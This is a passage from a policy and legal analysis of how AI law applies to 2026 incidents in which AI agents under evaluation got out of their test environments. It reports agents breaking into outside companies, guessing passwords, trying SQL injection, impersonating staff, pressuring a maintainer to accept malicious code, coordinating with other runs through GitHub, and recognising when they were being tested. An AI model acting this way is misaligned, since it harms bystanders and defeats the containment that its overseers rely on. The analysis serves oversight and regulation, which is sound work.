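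Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The incidents suggest that developers could comply fully and still have very little to report. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

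### What OpenAI filed in Brussels

OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about the wiki. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this but would not say when it arrived. TNW points out that the date matters most, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires a report without undue delay. The Commission also hasn't said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy.

OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which would have given it five or 15 days to file a report, depending on the kind of harm. Its leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. If either deadline applied and OpenAI filed only after going public, it was very probably late. But the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it's quite possible that no deadline applied and OpenAI filed as a precaution.

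Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. It has also sent OpenAI and Anthropic the requests for information that Virkkunen disclosed in October.

For Hugging Face, the argument under Article 55 depends partly on how much the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, contributed. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to the prototype, but one GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied the rows from a private dataset into a public one. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in Europe, and these actions would have been a security breach even without the prototype. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue that only an unreleased model was responsible.

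### Computer misuse

None of the laws on hacking depends on whether a system is being tested or deployed. In the United States, the main one is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The models' actions at Hugging Face match most of that description. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute about a foreign state deliberately doing the same thing, he called it a likely criminal violation of the Act.

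That comparison depends mostly on the word "deliberately". Software can't commit a crime, so a prosecutor would need to show that a person at OpenAI intended the access, and carelessness isn't enough. OpenAI had tried to keep its models off the internet. Its staff had seen some warning signs by early July, but those concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own network and getting online. They didn't show that anyone wanted or expected a break-in at another company.

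Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. They still have to prove intentional access. The Act also rules out claims for negligent software design, which is how a victim might otherwise describe the problem.

The basic offence under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access and to know that it is unauthorised. Deliberately giving a model internet access doesn't by itself establish that intent. AISI meant Mythos 5 to be online, but it didn't mean the model to act against outsiders. A tester who watched a model break into a stranger's server and let it carry on, or who restarted the same test after seeing what the model did, would be at much greater risk of prosecution.

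Australia's federal criminal code has a similar offence of causing unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. It also requires intention and knowledge. The test file that OpenAI's agent created might count as a modification. The code makes it somewhat easier to hold companies responsible, because a court can attribute a state of mind to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor would still need to show that a human committed the act on the company's behalf. The code mentions a company's "agents", but a court would be unlikely to include a computer program, because in law an agent is somebody who acts for another.

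### Data breach laws

Data breach laws also apply to tests, but they place the main duty on the organisation that loses the data. KQED notes that in California a hacked company must disclose a breach of personal data, but nobody has to make a comparable public disclosure about the AI that did the hacking. Since January 2026, California has generally required the hacked company to tell affected residents within 30 days.

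A company that receives a developer's apology can therefore have legal duties of its own. Anthropic's model downloaded user data in bulk from one organisation, which hadn't noticed the intrusion. If the data included personal information covered by breach laws, the organisation's time to notify people would have begun when it learned of the breach, probably from Anthropic. It would then have depended on Anthropic for an accurate account of what the model took.

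In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation normally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An AI agent's developer might also have duties. If the agent copies customer records and they end up in the developer's test logs, the developer is storing personal data it never had permission to collect. But it could hardly delete the records immediately, because investigators need them.

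These laws don't cover data that isn't personal. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to personal information. If that is correct, the Medicare breach would not have required notice under Australia's privacy law. Hugging Face's private code repositories are commercially valuable, but losing them isn't in itself a breach of personal data.

### Negligence

Negligence fits these incidents best, because it doesn't require intent. A victim has to show that the developer owed it a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take that care, and caused damage that the law compensates. In California, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it acted autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

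A victim suing OpenAI would probably begin with the restart on 7 July, two days after staff discovered that agents in this kind of test had taken over part of the research environment. OpenAI could reply that it had closed the routes it knew about, and that the agents then found a flaw nobody had known about. A court would have to decide whether a careful company would have waited longer, or at least watched more closely.

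The machines were online because nobody had properly checked that they were offline, not because of an unknown flaw. Anthropic has acknowledged that careful checks before the evaluations and live monitoring during them could have exposed the problem sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. Irregular built the environments, so a victim might sue either company or both. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that statement concerns engineering and isn't an admission of liability.

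A tester who deliberately connects a test to the internet can't claim to be surprised that the model could reach other people's systems. But that tester may also have had more reason to set clear limits and monitor the model, and a court would consider whether it did so. Testing with a deliberate, well-monitored connection could be more careful than testing in an isolated environment that nobody has checked.

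Whether a developer should have foreseen the harm depends on when it happened. Before July 2026, a developer could argue that no model had ever done such a thing, although Anthropic had already described milder versions of the same recklessness in documents about earlier models. That argument became much weaker within two weeks. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two such announcements didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

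The main obstacle for victims is that American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, without injury or damage to property. That rule might exclude the wages Hugging Face paid its staff to investigate the attack. Deleted records are a better basis for a claim, although courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. A developer could also argue that the victim was partly to blame, since Claude got into some systems by exploiting weak passwords. In many states, the victim's share of the blame would reduce any award.

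### Investigations

The strongest official reaction came from Australia, where the direct damage seems to have been small. Prime Minister Albanese ordered an urgent review and said the government would seek advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The government also set up a taskforce and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It has had to examine its own performance too, because the news took nine days to get from the inbox at Services Australia to his office. No prosecution appears to have followed by early December 2026.

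Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but, according to Mission Local, had little success. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement about Hugging Face. After Anthropic's October report, the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems, IANS reported.

Much of what the public knows comes from investigators the companies invited. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to activity from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. METR and Redwood also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR lets it see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend.

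A negligence claim would depend on the questions that OpenAI kept out of the METR and Redwood review. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and can ask those questions without OpenAI's consent. He can compel companies to produce documents. He enforces the state's law on unfair business practices as well as SB 53, so he could bring a case even if the emergency office was right that OpenAI had nothing to report. He does not appear to have announced any findings by early December.

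## Whether an evaluation on a live network should count as deployment

Investigations and lawsuits start after a test has harmed somebody. Duties under AI law could start earlier, but many apply only once a system is released or deployed, and neither the EU AI Act nor the three state laws clearly treat a live-network evaluation as release or deployment. Legislators could count such an evaluation as deployment, continue to treat it as a test, or give it its own category, as California does for prototype cars on public roads.

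These three positions are reconstructions. Each combines arguments from people who have defended part of it and might not accept the rest.

### Counting it as deployment

Deployment duties exist because a released model can harm people outside the company. A model that acts on a live network during a test can harm people outside the company too, so the reason for the duties also applies to the test.

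Outsiders are worse off during a test than after release in two respects. First, they may not have agreed to be involved, whereas a customer has chosen to use the product. In the test described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a real open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer had agreed to review code from strangers, but not to take part in an experiment. Second, the model under test may be running without its usual safeguards.

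Toh supports part of this position by calling for safeguards on risky internal uses. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on deployment and more on models the public can't use. They write that OpenAI "deployed" its models in the Hugging Face evaluation, though they propose better reporting, not the full set of release duties. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) both argue that the EU AI Act can cover a model its developer never releases. This supports the position only indirectly, because a law can cover a model without treating every test of it as a release.

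Developers have also conceded part of the argument. Anthropic concluded from its first three incidents that evaluation environments increasingly need to meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in.

But the danger to outsiders shows only that some duty should apply to these tests, not that the duties attached to release are the right ones. The transparency report that the state laws require would not have helped the maintainer.

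### Leaving it as a test

Deployment duties are written for products with customers. They are a poor fit for a prototype that nobody plans to sell, because it has no release date and may have no intended uses to publish.

Safety is another argument for not counting tests as deployment. Developers use evaluations to decide what safeguards a released model needs. If hacking tests required as much legal work as a product launch, developers might run fewer of them or make them less realistic, and then release models they understood less well.

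Counting an evaluation on a live network as deployment might hurt independent evaluators first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that these evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. A developer would have one more reason to refuse them access if the law treated its model as released whenever an evaluator connected it to the internet.

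The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois in effect decided that such an evaluation is not deployment when they exempted access given mainly for evaluation. They were probably thinking of laboratories that receive a model, not of third parties whose servers the model attacks. Küsters reads the EU's exemption for testing in a similar way, but he also wants a channel for reporting incidents before release.

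The more a law demanded, the more tests it would discourage. Companies still test driverless cars in California, even though the state requires permits and monthly reports. But Uber moved its cars to Arizona in 2016 rather than get a $150 permit. A developer could move an evaluation to servers in another state much more easily than Uber moved its cars.

Testers have also voluntarily given up some live access. AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests and now requires staff to justify it. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to run cyber tests offline unless it can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside the agreed scope. This weakens the claim that a legal limit would ruin evaluations, because careful testers already accept similar limits. But a tester can reverse its own policy within days if the results are poor, while a statute is much harder to change.

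### Giving it a category of its own

California's testing permits put conditions on prototype cars without requiring the cars to be ready for customers. Live-network evaluations could similarly have conditions meant to protect bystanders.

One of the closest proposals comes from Epoch AI, a group that researches AI progress and was itself a bystander to an evaluation. In October 2026, the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on Epoch AI's live website. They impersonated its staff and attempted an SQL injection, which hides database commands in the text entered into something like a search box. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) counts three such events and reports that the agents got no private data.

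*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) says that Epoch then proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. These are industry standards, and turning them into a legal category would be a further step. Küsters' comparison with test flights, which accident investigators examine along with certified ones, also supports reporting on tests.

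A public road has visible edges, and a regulator can list the streets a company may use. But an agent can move from one server to any other in the world, so a permit listing its allowed destinations would be useful only if the tester could enforce it. A new category between ordinary testing and deployment would also give companies two boundaries to dispute. The EU already has a category for real-world testing, but its definition was written for products with an intended purpose and probably leaves out most tests of general-purpose models.

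A separate category still has the strongest case of the three options. It could protect strangers during a test without requiring paperwork designed for a product launch. Whether it would work depends on which tests it covered and how much useful testing it prevented.

### Reading live pages and changing live systems

Realism matters partly because models can notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that models adapt their behaviour in response. A developer that uses only obvious mock-ups may therefore learn only how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested. Neely writes that when Trajectory redirected its agents to a local copy of Epoch's website, they worked out that it was a copy and went back to the live site twice.

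Letting a model read live pages makes a test much more realistic, because real websites are cluttered, change without warning and contain information that no tester thought to copy. The burden on others is small, since a site's owner usually only has to handle some extra traffic.

Letting a model change live systems adds much less to an evaluation. A hacking evaluation measures whether a model can break into a target, and the tester can own that target, so a break-in at a stranger's company adds little to the measurement. AISI says it gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a tester could supply those from a store of approved software. For a test that involves changing something like a flight booking, a willing airline could provide a test account.

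A mock-up can't fully show whether a model would hold back if it knew the victim was real. In one of the simulations Anthropic based on its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet. This loss of realism is serious, and the only way to avoid it completely is to put a real system at risk, which a developer can do with the owner's agreement.

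The distinction between reading and changing a system can also fail in practice, because a request for a web page can carry a command. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, describe agents that were looking for public data and unsuccessfully tried a basic SQL injection on a US Department of Education site. Agents also sent requests through a Portuguese web archive, using a feature meant for saving pages. A tester that promises read-only access therefore needs software that blocks other kinds of request, not just an instruction to the model.

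### Accidents and the incentive to look for them

If the law treated a test as deployment from the moment the model contacted an outside system, a developer required to publish a report before deployment would have no way to time the report ahead of a contact it didn't expect. Every accidental contact would therefore put the developer in breach, however well it had isolated the model.

A strict rule like this would reward developers for isolating their tests, which is what bystanders want. But it would treat a developer whose careful checks missed an unknown flaw the same as one that never checked. Developers would also find the rule harder to follow as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will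 solve this.

The greater danger is that developers would stop looking for incidents. Developers found most of the known victims in 2026 by searching their own records. If every discovery had turned an old test into an unlawful deployment, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to advise against the wider search that followed the company's fourth incident.

Arnold and Llerena identify the same problem with risk assessments. If no rule sets a minimum for assessments, a company that has to report only what they find gains by assessing less. They suggest minimum requirements, together with reports that companies can anonymise and combine. For live-network evaluations, a law could require developers to search their logs at regular intervals, whether or not they suspected anything. Failing to search would then be a breach, but finding and reporting an accident would not in itself be one.

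Contact with an outsider is still a sensible trigger for notifying the victim and the regulator, since there is nothing to report until it happens. But it comes too late to trigger precautions, which a developer has to take before the test begins.

### Six possible triggers

A law could use any of at least six facts to decide which tests need precautions.

Intended access is the simplest trigger to apply, because the developer knows whether it meant to connect the model to a live network. It would cover AISI's test but miss the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Used alone, it would also favour a developer that assumed its environment was offline and never checked.

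Actual contact would catch those accidents, but only after the damage.

Whether an AI system can change outside systems depends on the set-up, regardless of intent. An engineer can test for this ability in advance by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment. That check would probably have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises, but not the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents used. If "ability" included every conceivable escape, the trigger would cover every hacking test of a strong model. Legislators would therefore have to limit the trigger to connections that a competent check would find.

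A penetration test differs from a break-in because the system's owner has permitted it. The permission has to come from the owner because models and testers can both be wrong about which systems a test covers. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies after guessing credentials it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company had chosen a fictional name for a target without noticing that it matched a real domain.

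Making it clearer to a model whether it has permission can help. When Anthropic re-ran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But requiring express permission for everything would end ordinary browsing, because an agent can't write to the owners of 500 public pages before reading them. A server's owner also can't consent for everyone whose data is on it.

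Reversibility is hard to judge in advance. A company can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't make someone forget a password they have read. The sender of a false tip to the police can withdraw it, but an officer may already have spent a day investigating it. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how strict the precautions should be than for deciding whether any apply.

A developer knows for certain whether it has removed an agent's safeguards, and removing them makes the agent more dangerous. But that alone doesn't show that anyone outside is exposed. A model without filters is unlikely to hurt a stranger if it runs on a properly sealed machine, and even with all its filters on, a model can still send a form to the wrong office.

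The table applies the six triggers to six cases. "Yes" means that the trigger would bring the case under the rules.

| Case | Intended access | Actual contact | Able to change outside systems | Owner hasn't agreed | Hard to reverse | Safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained exercise | No | No | No | No outside owner | No | Often |
| Contained exercise with a faulty connection | No | Only if the model uses it | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Often |
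| Read-only browsing | Yes | Yes | No, if the limits hold | Rarely, for public pages | Rarely | Varies |
| Form submission on real sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Often | Varies |
| Authorised testing of a willing company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly | Often |
| Internal coding agents with web access | Yes | Yes | Usually | Varies | Possibly | Usually not |

No single column sensibly separates testing from deployment. Judging by intended access would count harmless browsing as deployment but miss the case where a faulty connection unintentionally gave the system network access. Whether safeguards are on is also a poor criterion, because they can be off in the sealed exercise, where no outsider is exposed, and on when an agent files a false form.

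Two of the triggers work well in combination. An evaluation would then count as deployment if the model can change systems outside the test and their owners haven't agreed to it. This rule excludes the cases of the sealed exercise and the willing company, and it excludes browsing as long as the technical limits hold. It covers the faulty connection from the start, even before the model has found it.

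Forms need more judgement, because a public website invites some submissions. An airline's booking form is for people who mean to fly, so a test agent that reserves 200 seats and cancels them is misusing it. Some sites also have checks meant to stop bots, which are a fairly clear sign that the owner hasn't agreed to automated submissions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists benchmark runs in which several models, including Grok 4.5, tried to register with the US Environmental Protection Agency and get past such a check, although nobody has established that any of them succeeded.

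Internal coding agents are the most awkward case. An agent that can publish code or post comments on other people's projects can change outside systems, and the company using it may not have asked anyone's permission. But a rule that covered all such agents would apply to software companies that have never trained a model. These agents are doing work rather than being tested, so they should normally fall under the rules on internal use, not under a category for evaluations.

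A developer could exploit the distinction between testing and work by labelling a test as work. Checking which safeguards are in place would help settle such cases. Anthropic says that it runs its most autonomous internal agents in isolated environments or under classifiers that block dangerous actions, whereas it runs its cyber evaluations without the usual safeguards. If a developer gave a coding agent free use of the web and switched those protections off, outsiders would face much the same danger as in a live-network evaluation. The same precautions should then apply, whatever the developer called the activity.

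### Single runs or whole programmes

In its first review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. If every run carried the same risk independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be one minus the chance that every run finished without one.

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 35% |
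| 100,000 | 99% |

Precautions should apply to a whole testing programme, meaning all the runs that share the same environment, tools and level of safeguards. Requiring a permit for each run would be unreasonable at this rate, but a developer that runs 100,000 tests should expect a break-in and have a plan for it.

The causes of the incidents also support this. One wrong setting can leave every run in an exercise online. AISI found that a misconfigured task had led agents in a number of runs to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Checking the set-up once before the first run could catch either mistake.

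Developers could split one large programme into small pieces to stay under a threshold, so a law would have to count runs with the same set-up together.

The 43 per million figure is not a general rate at which AI agents break into systems. Four of the six runs hit the same company, so there were three separate incidents, or about 21 per million. The first search also missed a seventh break-in. Anthropic reports that the runs involved lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one run can expose outsiders for much longer than another.

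The choice of what to count matters even more. Anthropic's wider search covered 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Seven break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about 0.015 per million. By contrast, when AISI gave agents open internet access and a hard task, it found that they had acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This count included failed attempts, which Anthropic's did not. Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator that took any of these figures as typical could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

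The runs in AISI's test weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Stopping that agent would not have removed what it had left for the others. A tester that watches each run separately could miss such links between runs, which is another reason to supervise the programme as a whole.

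### Contained use and deliberate release of modified organisms

The EU has had separate rules since 1990 for genetically modified organisms kept behind barriers and for those released into the environment. Directive 2009/41 now covers the contained use of modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria in a sealed laboratory, and sorts the work into four risk classes. For the lowest class, a laboratory mainly has to notify the authority before it first uses its premises for such work, but for the two highest it needs written consent.

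Directive 2001/18 covers deliberate release, which means introducing an organism into the environment on purpose without specific containment measures. It requires separate authorisations for field trials and for sales. A company that wants to grow experimental maize in an open field needs consent from the national authority, which normally has 90 days to respond and must consult the public.

A field trial therefore counts as neither laboratory work nor a product launch, much like a test of a driverless car on a public road. The rules on accidents would also suit AI. If bacteria escape from a laboratory and could cause harm, the law treats the escape as an accident rather than reclassifying the experiment as a deliberate release, and the laboratory must tell the authority immediately. The laboratory has containment duties before anything escapes, so it is regulated even if it never intends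 a release.

Unlike bacteria, however, an AI agent may search for a way out of containment. Biologists also usually know a good deal about an organism before choosing its class, whereas developers run evaluations to find out what a new model can do. If it isn't clear which of two classes applies, the directive requires the laboratory to use the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for the weaker ones. A similar rule for AI could require developers to contain a new model at least as strictly as the most capable model they had already tested.

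## What developers would have to do if it counted

Suppose a large Californian developer hires an evaluator in New York to test how well its unreleased agent collects information from real websites. The evaluator gets access on 22 February 2027 and starts 500 runs every weekday from 1 to 26 March, 10,000 in all, with live internet access and without the usual safeguards.

On 10 March, one agent assigned to find a museum's attendance figures guesses an administrator's password and copies the records of 3,000 ticket buyers. The evaluator notices this in its logs on 12 March and tells the developer the same day.

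A single break-in is a moderate assumption. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, 10,000 runs would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one break-in. At the rate in AISI's open-internet test, agents would act against outsiders in about 820 of those 10,000 runs.

### The same test under four sets of rules

The table shows what the developer would have to do under the state laws as they stand, those laws without their exclusion for evaluation, the EU's conditions for real-world testing, and a staged permit like the one for driverless cars. The last two are hypothetical because neither scheme covers a test like this one.

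| | State laws today | Without the evaluation exclusion | EU testing conditions | Staged permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Nothing specific to the test | Publish a transparency report by 22 February | Submit a plan by 29 January, register the test, obtain consent | Apply by 28 December, with a safety case and proof of insurance |
| During the runs | Keep the promises in its safety framework | The same, with a new report for any substantially modified version | Qualified people oversee the test | Named supervisors watch the runs and can stop them |
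| After 12 March | No report, unless the agent's deception raised the risk of catastrophe | The same | Report a serious incident, then fix the problem, suspend or stop | Report by 17 March; the regulator may restrict or suspend the test |
| After the last run | Include any internal-use risk assessment in the next summary to the state | The same | Notify the authority of the final outcomes | File a monthly report by 15 April |
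| Tell the museum? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Under current state laws, the developer probably owes no report even if the agent forged its logs to hide the break-in, because the logs belong to the evaluator. If the agent deceived the developer and the other conditions were met, reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 15 March and in California by 27 March.

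The second rule removes the exemption for access given mainly for evaluation. The developer would then count as deploying the agent on 22 February, when the evaluator receives it. It would have to publish a transparency report even if the evaluator's test were sealed and offline, but it could run all 10,000 live tests with its own staff without publishing one. Removing the exemption would therefore discourage outside evaluation and still not cover in-house tests on the live internet. Legislators would have to write a new trigger to cover those.

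Under the EU's conditions, the developer could start on 1 March only if the authority had approved the plan by then or its silence counted as approval. The developer would also have to work out which authority to ask. Under Article 60, the plan goes to the authority in the country where the test happens, but the evaluator's servers are in New York and the websites could be in 40 countries. A law for agents would work better if it chose the authority by where the developer or evaluator runs the test from.

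Under a staged permit, the developer would first test the system on copies of websites in an isolated environment, much as a car company starts on a private track. It would then move to live runs under close supervision, live runs with lighter supervision, and finally release. If the review took nine weeks, as in the robotaxi start-up example, the developer would have to apply by 28 December for a four-week test. Nine weeks is a long wait for one test, but a two-year permit like California's could cover every later test with the same set-up.

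None of the four would make the developer tell the museum, so the museum might never find out. The road rules don't need such a duty, because someone hit by a car usually knows it. The EU wrote its conditions mainly for participants, who already know about the test.

### Responsibility when an outside evaluator runs the test

The state laws put their duties on the company that trained the model, so an evaluator that doesn't train models has no duties under them. The EU's conditions make the provider responsible and require it and the organisation trying out the system to agree on who does what. In California, the car manufacturer holds the testing permit even if a contractor does the driving.

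California's arrangement suits the example best, because the developer can usually stop the agent. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off the agent's access to it. The developer loses this control if it gives the evaluator a copy of the weights. It also can't recall a program the agent has already left running on someone else's machine.

The developer can't easily inspect the evaluator's network from outside, so the evaluator should be responsible for the connections, the instructions and the local monitoring, and for telling the developer at once when something goes wrong. Anthropic found that a company-wide security effort in the spring of 2026 had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Anthropic had generally reviewed only samples of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. It now asks every organisation that tests its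 unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

A commitment between the two companies gives the museum no rights against either. A law could let the museum recover its costs from both and leave them to divide the bill. The museum would then not have to find out whose mistake caused the break-in.

Making the developer responsible reduces the evaluator's independence. A developer that watches every run learns what the evaluator is looking for and could stop a test that is producing embarrassing results. The developer should have to record a reason for each stop, and the evaluator should be free to show those reasons to a regulator. If an evaluator buys ordinary access to a released model and never tells the developer about the test, the main duties have to fall on the evaluator, since nobody else knows that precautions are necessary.

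### Which duties transfer

| Duty | Does it transfer? | Form it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report before each test | No | A short public summary afterwards |
| Consent of everyone affected | Only where the tester knows them beforehand | Permission from the owners of systems that the tasks are meant to change |
| Fixed amount of earlier testing | Badly | Contained runs that show whether the monitoring works |
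| Reversible results | Partly | Test accounts and a record of every outside change |
| Time limit | Partly | A limit on runs as well as weeks |
| Testing plan | Yes | One confidential plan for the whole programme |
| Registration number | Yes | A number that website owners can see in the agent's requests |
| Named person able to stop the test | Yes | Someone on duty whenever agents are running |
| Live monitoring | Yes | Software that blocks an action, ends the run and alerts that person |
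| Insurance | Yes, with clearer liability | Cover for the victim's investigation and repairs |
| Incident reports | Yes, with a wider definition | A brief notice first and details later |
| Notice to affected owners | Missing from all four schemes | Prompt written notice to a person who can act on it |

The transparency report is poorly suited to testing. A large developer would have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before running the evaluation that informs them, and it would reveal an unreleased product to its competitors. Publishing the detailed testing plan would be worse, because an agent with live internet access could find it and read about its own test.

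Evaluators can't get consent from every website before a test, because the agent chooses many of the sites while it works. When a task requires changing something on a website, such as booking a hotel room, the evaluator can get permission from one hotel and use software to block the agent from making changes anywhere else.

A rule modelled on California's mileage thresholds, with contained runs in place of miles, would need a very high threshold to show that live testing was safe. For 10,000 live runs to have less than a 5% chance of any break-in, the rate would have to be below about one in 195,000 runs. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 584,000 contained runs without a break-in. That calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that agents behave the same way in a copy of the internet, though they may behave differently if they recognise it as a copy. Contained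 runs are more useful for checking whether the monitoring software catches forbidden actions.

A rule can easily require a person with authority to stop the test, but that person can't do the job alone. If a developer starts 500 ten-hour runs a day, an average of about 200 agents are working at once. Software has to stop the individual runs, and the person has to decide whether the problem affects the others. On 12 March, for example, somebody should pause the remaining runs until they have confirmed that those runs can't also try passwords.

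Insurance would do little for the museum unless the law also made someone liable for its losses. If negligence law didn't cover purely financial losses, the insurer could decline to pay for the museum's investigation. So a legislature would need to specify which costs the tester must cover. Insurers would also have little history to use in setting a price. California's $5 million requirement for cars reflects risks of death and injury that a web-browsing test mostly doesn't create.

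Of all these duties, prompt notice would help the museum most. The museum could then change the password, find out what else the agent had touched and start any required customer notifications. The notice would have to reach someone competent to act on it, unlike OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, which went to an inbox for public tip-offs. It should explain what the agent did, what data the tester still holds and whom to call.

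### The proposals to extend SB 53

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August 2026 for laws that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These were incidents in which a model could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

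OpenAI had fought SB 1047, and it didn't support SB 53 until after the governor had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A Business Insider journalist suggested that the new request let OpenAI advertise how good its models were at hacking and take credit for restraining them. OpenAI's motives don't settle whether the amendment is a good one. Nathan Calvin, who had followed the company's lobbying on the bill, mocked its account of that history but still welcomed the request. He wrote that policymakers are still new to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

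In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief called for a further duty in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Developers would have to give an organisation prompt written notice if a model under development or evaluation got around the organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. The museum would get such a notice, but the police department that received a false homicide tip from Claude probably would not, because anyone could submit the form. A better rule would also cover harmful false submissions that don't involve getting around security.

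Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI on reports to government. They would have developers report events the authorities could learn from, such as an unexpected behaviour, a new hacking ability or a security failure. Each report should require less if developers have to report a wider range of events. In the example, the developer might send a short notice in March and the details after it had dealt with the break-in. Less serious events could wait for a periodic report. They note that evaluators such as METR prefer periodic reporting partly because it removes the incentive to rush assessments just before a release.

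They also want agencies to be able to refine the rules and demand more information. An investigator could then ask whether the evaluator had seen earlier warnings, how long detection took, and what the agent's instructions and incentives were. The brief incident summary that SB 53 requires doesn't have to include any of this.

On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. It favours letting companies design their own precautions while governments collect evidence and check the companies' claims, and concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. That reasoning supports notice and reporting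 duties now more clearly than it supports a full permit system. But it depends on the government receiving reports, and under SB 53 the museum break-in would not lead to one.

No amendment extending SB 53 to live-network evaluations appears to have passed by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. California enacted two related bills. AB 1405 sets up a register and standards for AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that assess AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813's framework as voluntary, so developers would not have to get an assessment.

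Governor Newsom reopened the larger question on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including reports on "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which appeared on 18 November. They include independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Compulsory testing at every stage would mean more tests of unreleased models, which would increase the need for rules on how testers protect outsiders.

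On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that any special session would more likely fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "full incident reporting" and shutdown powers into law. If the bills stall, SB 53 could still be amended more slowly through the updates that the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year (Governor of California, 2025).

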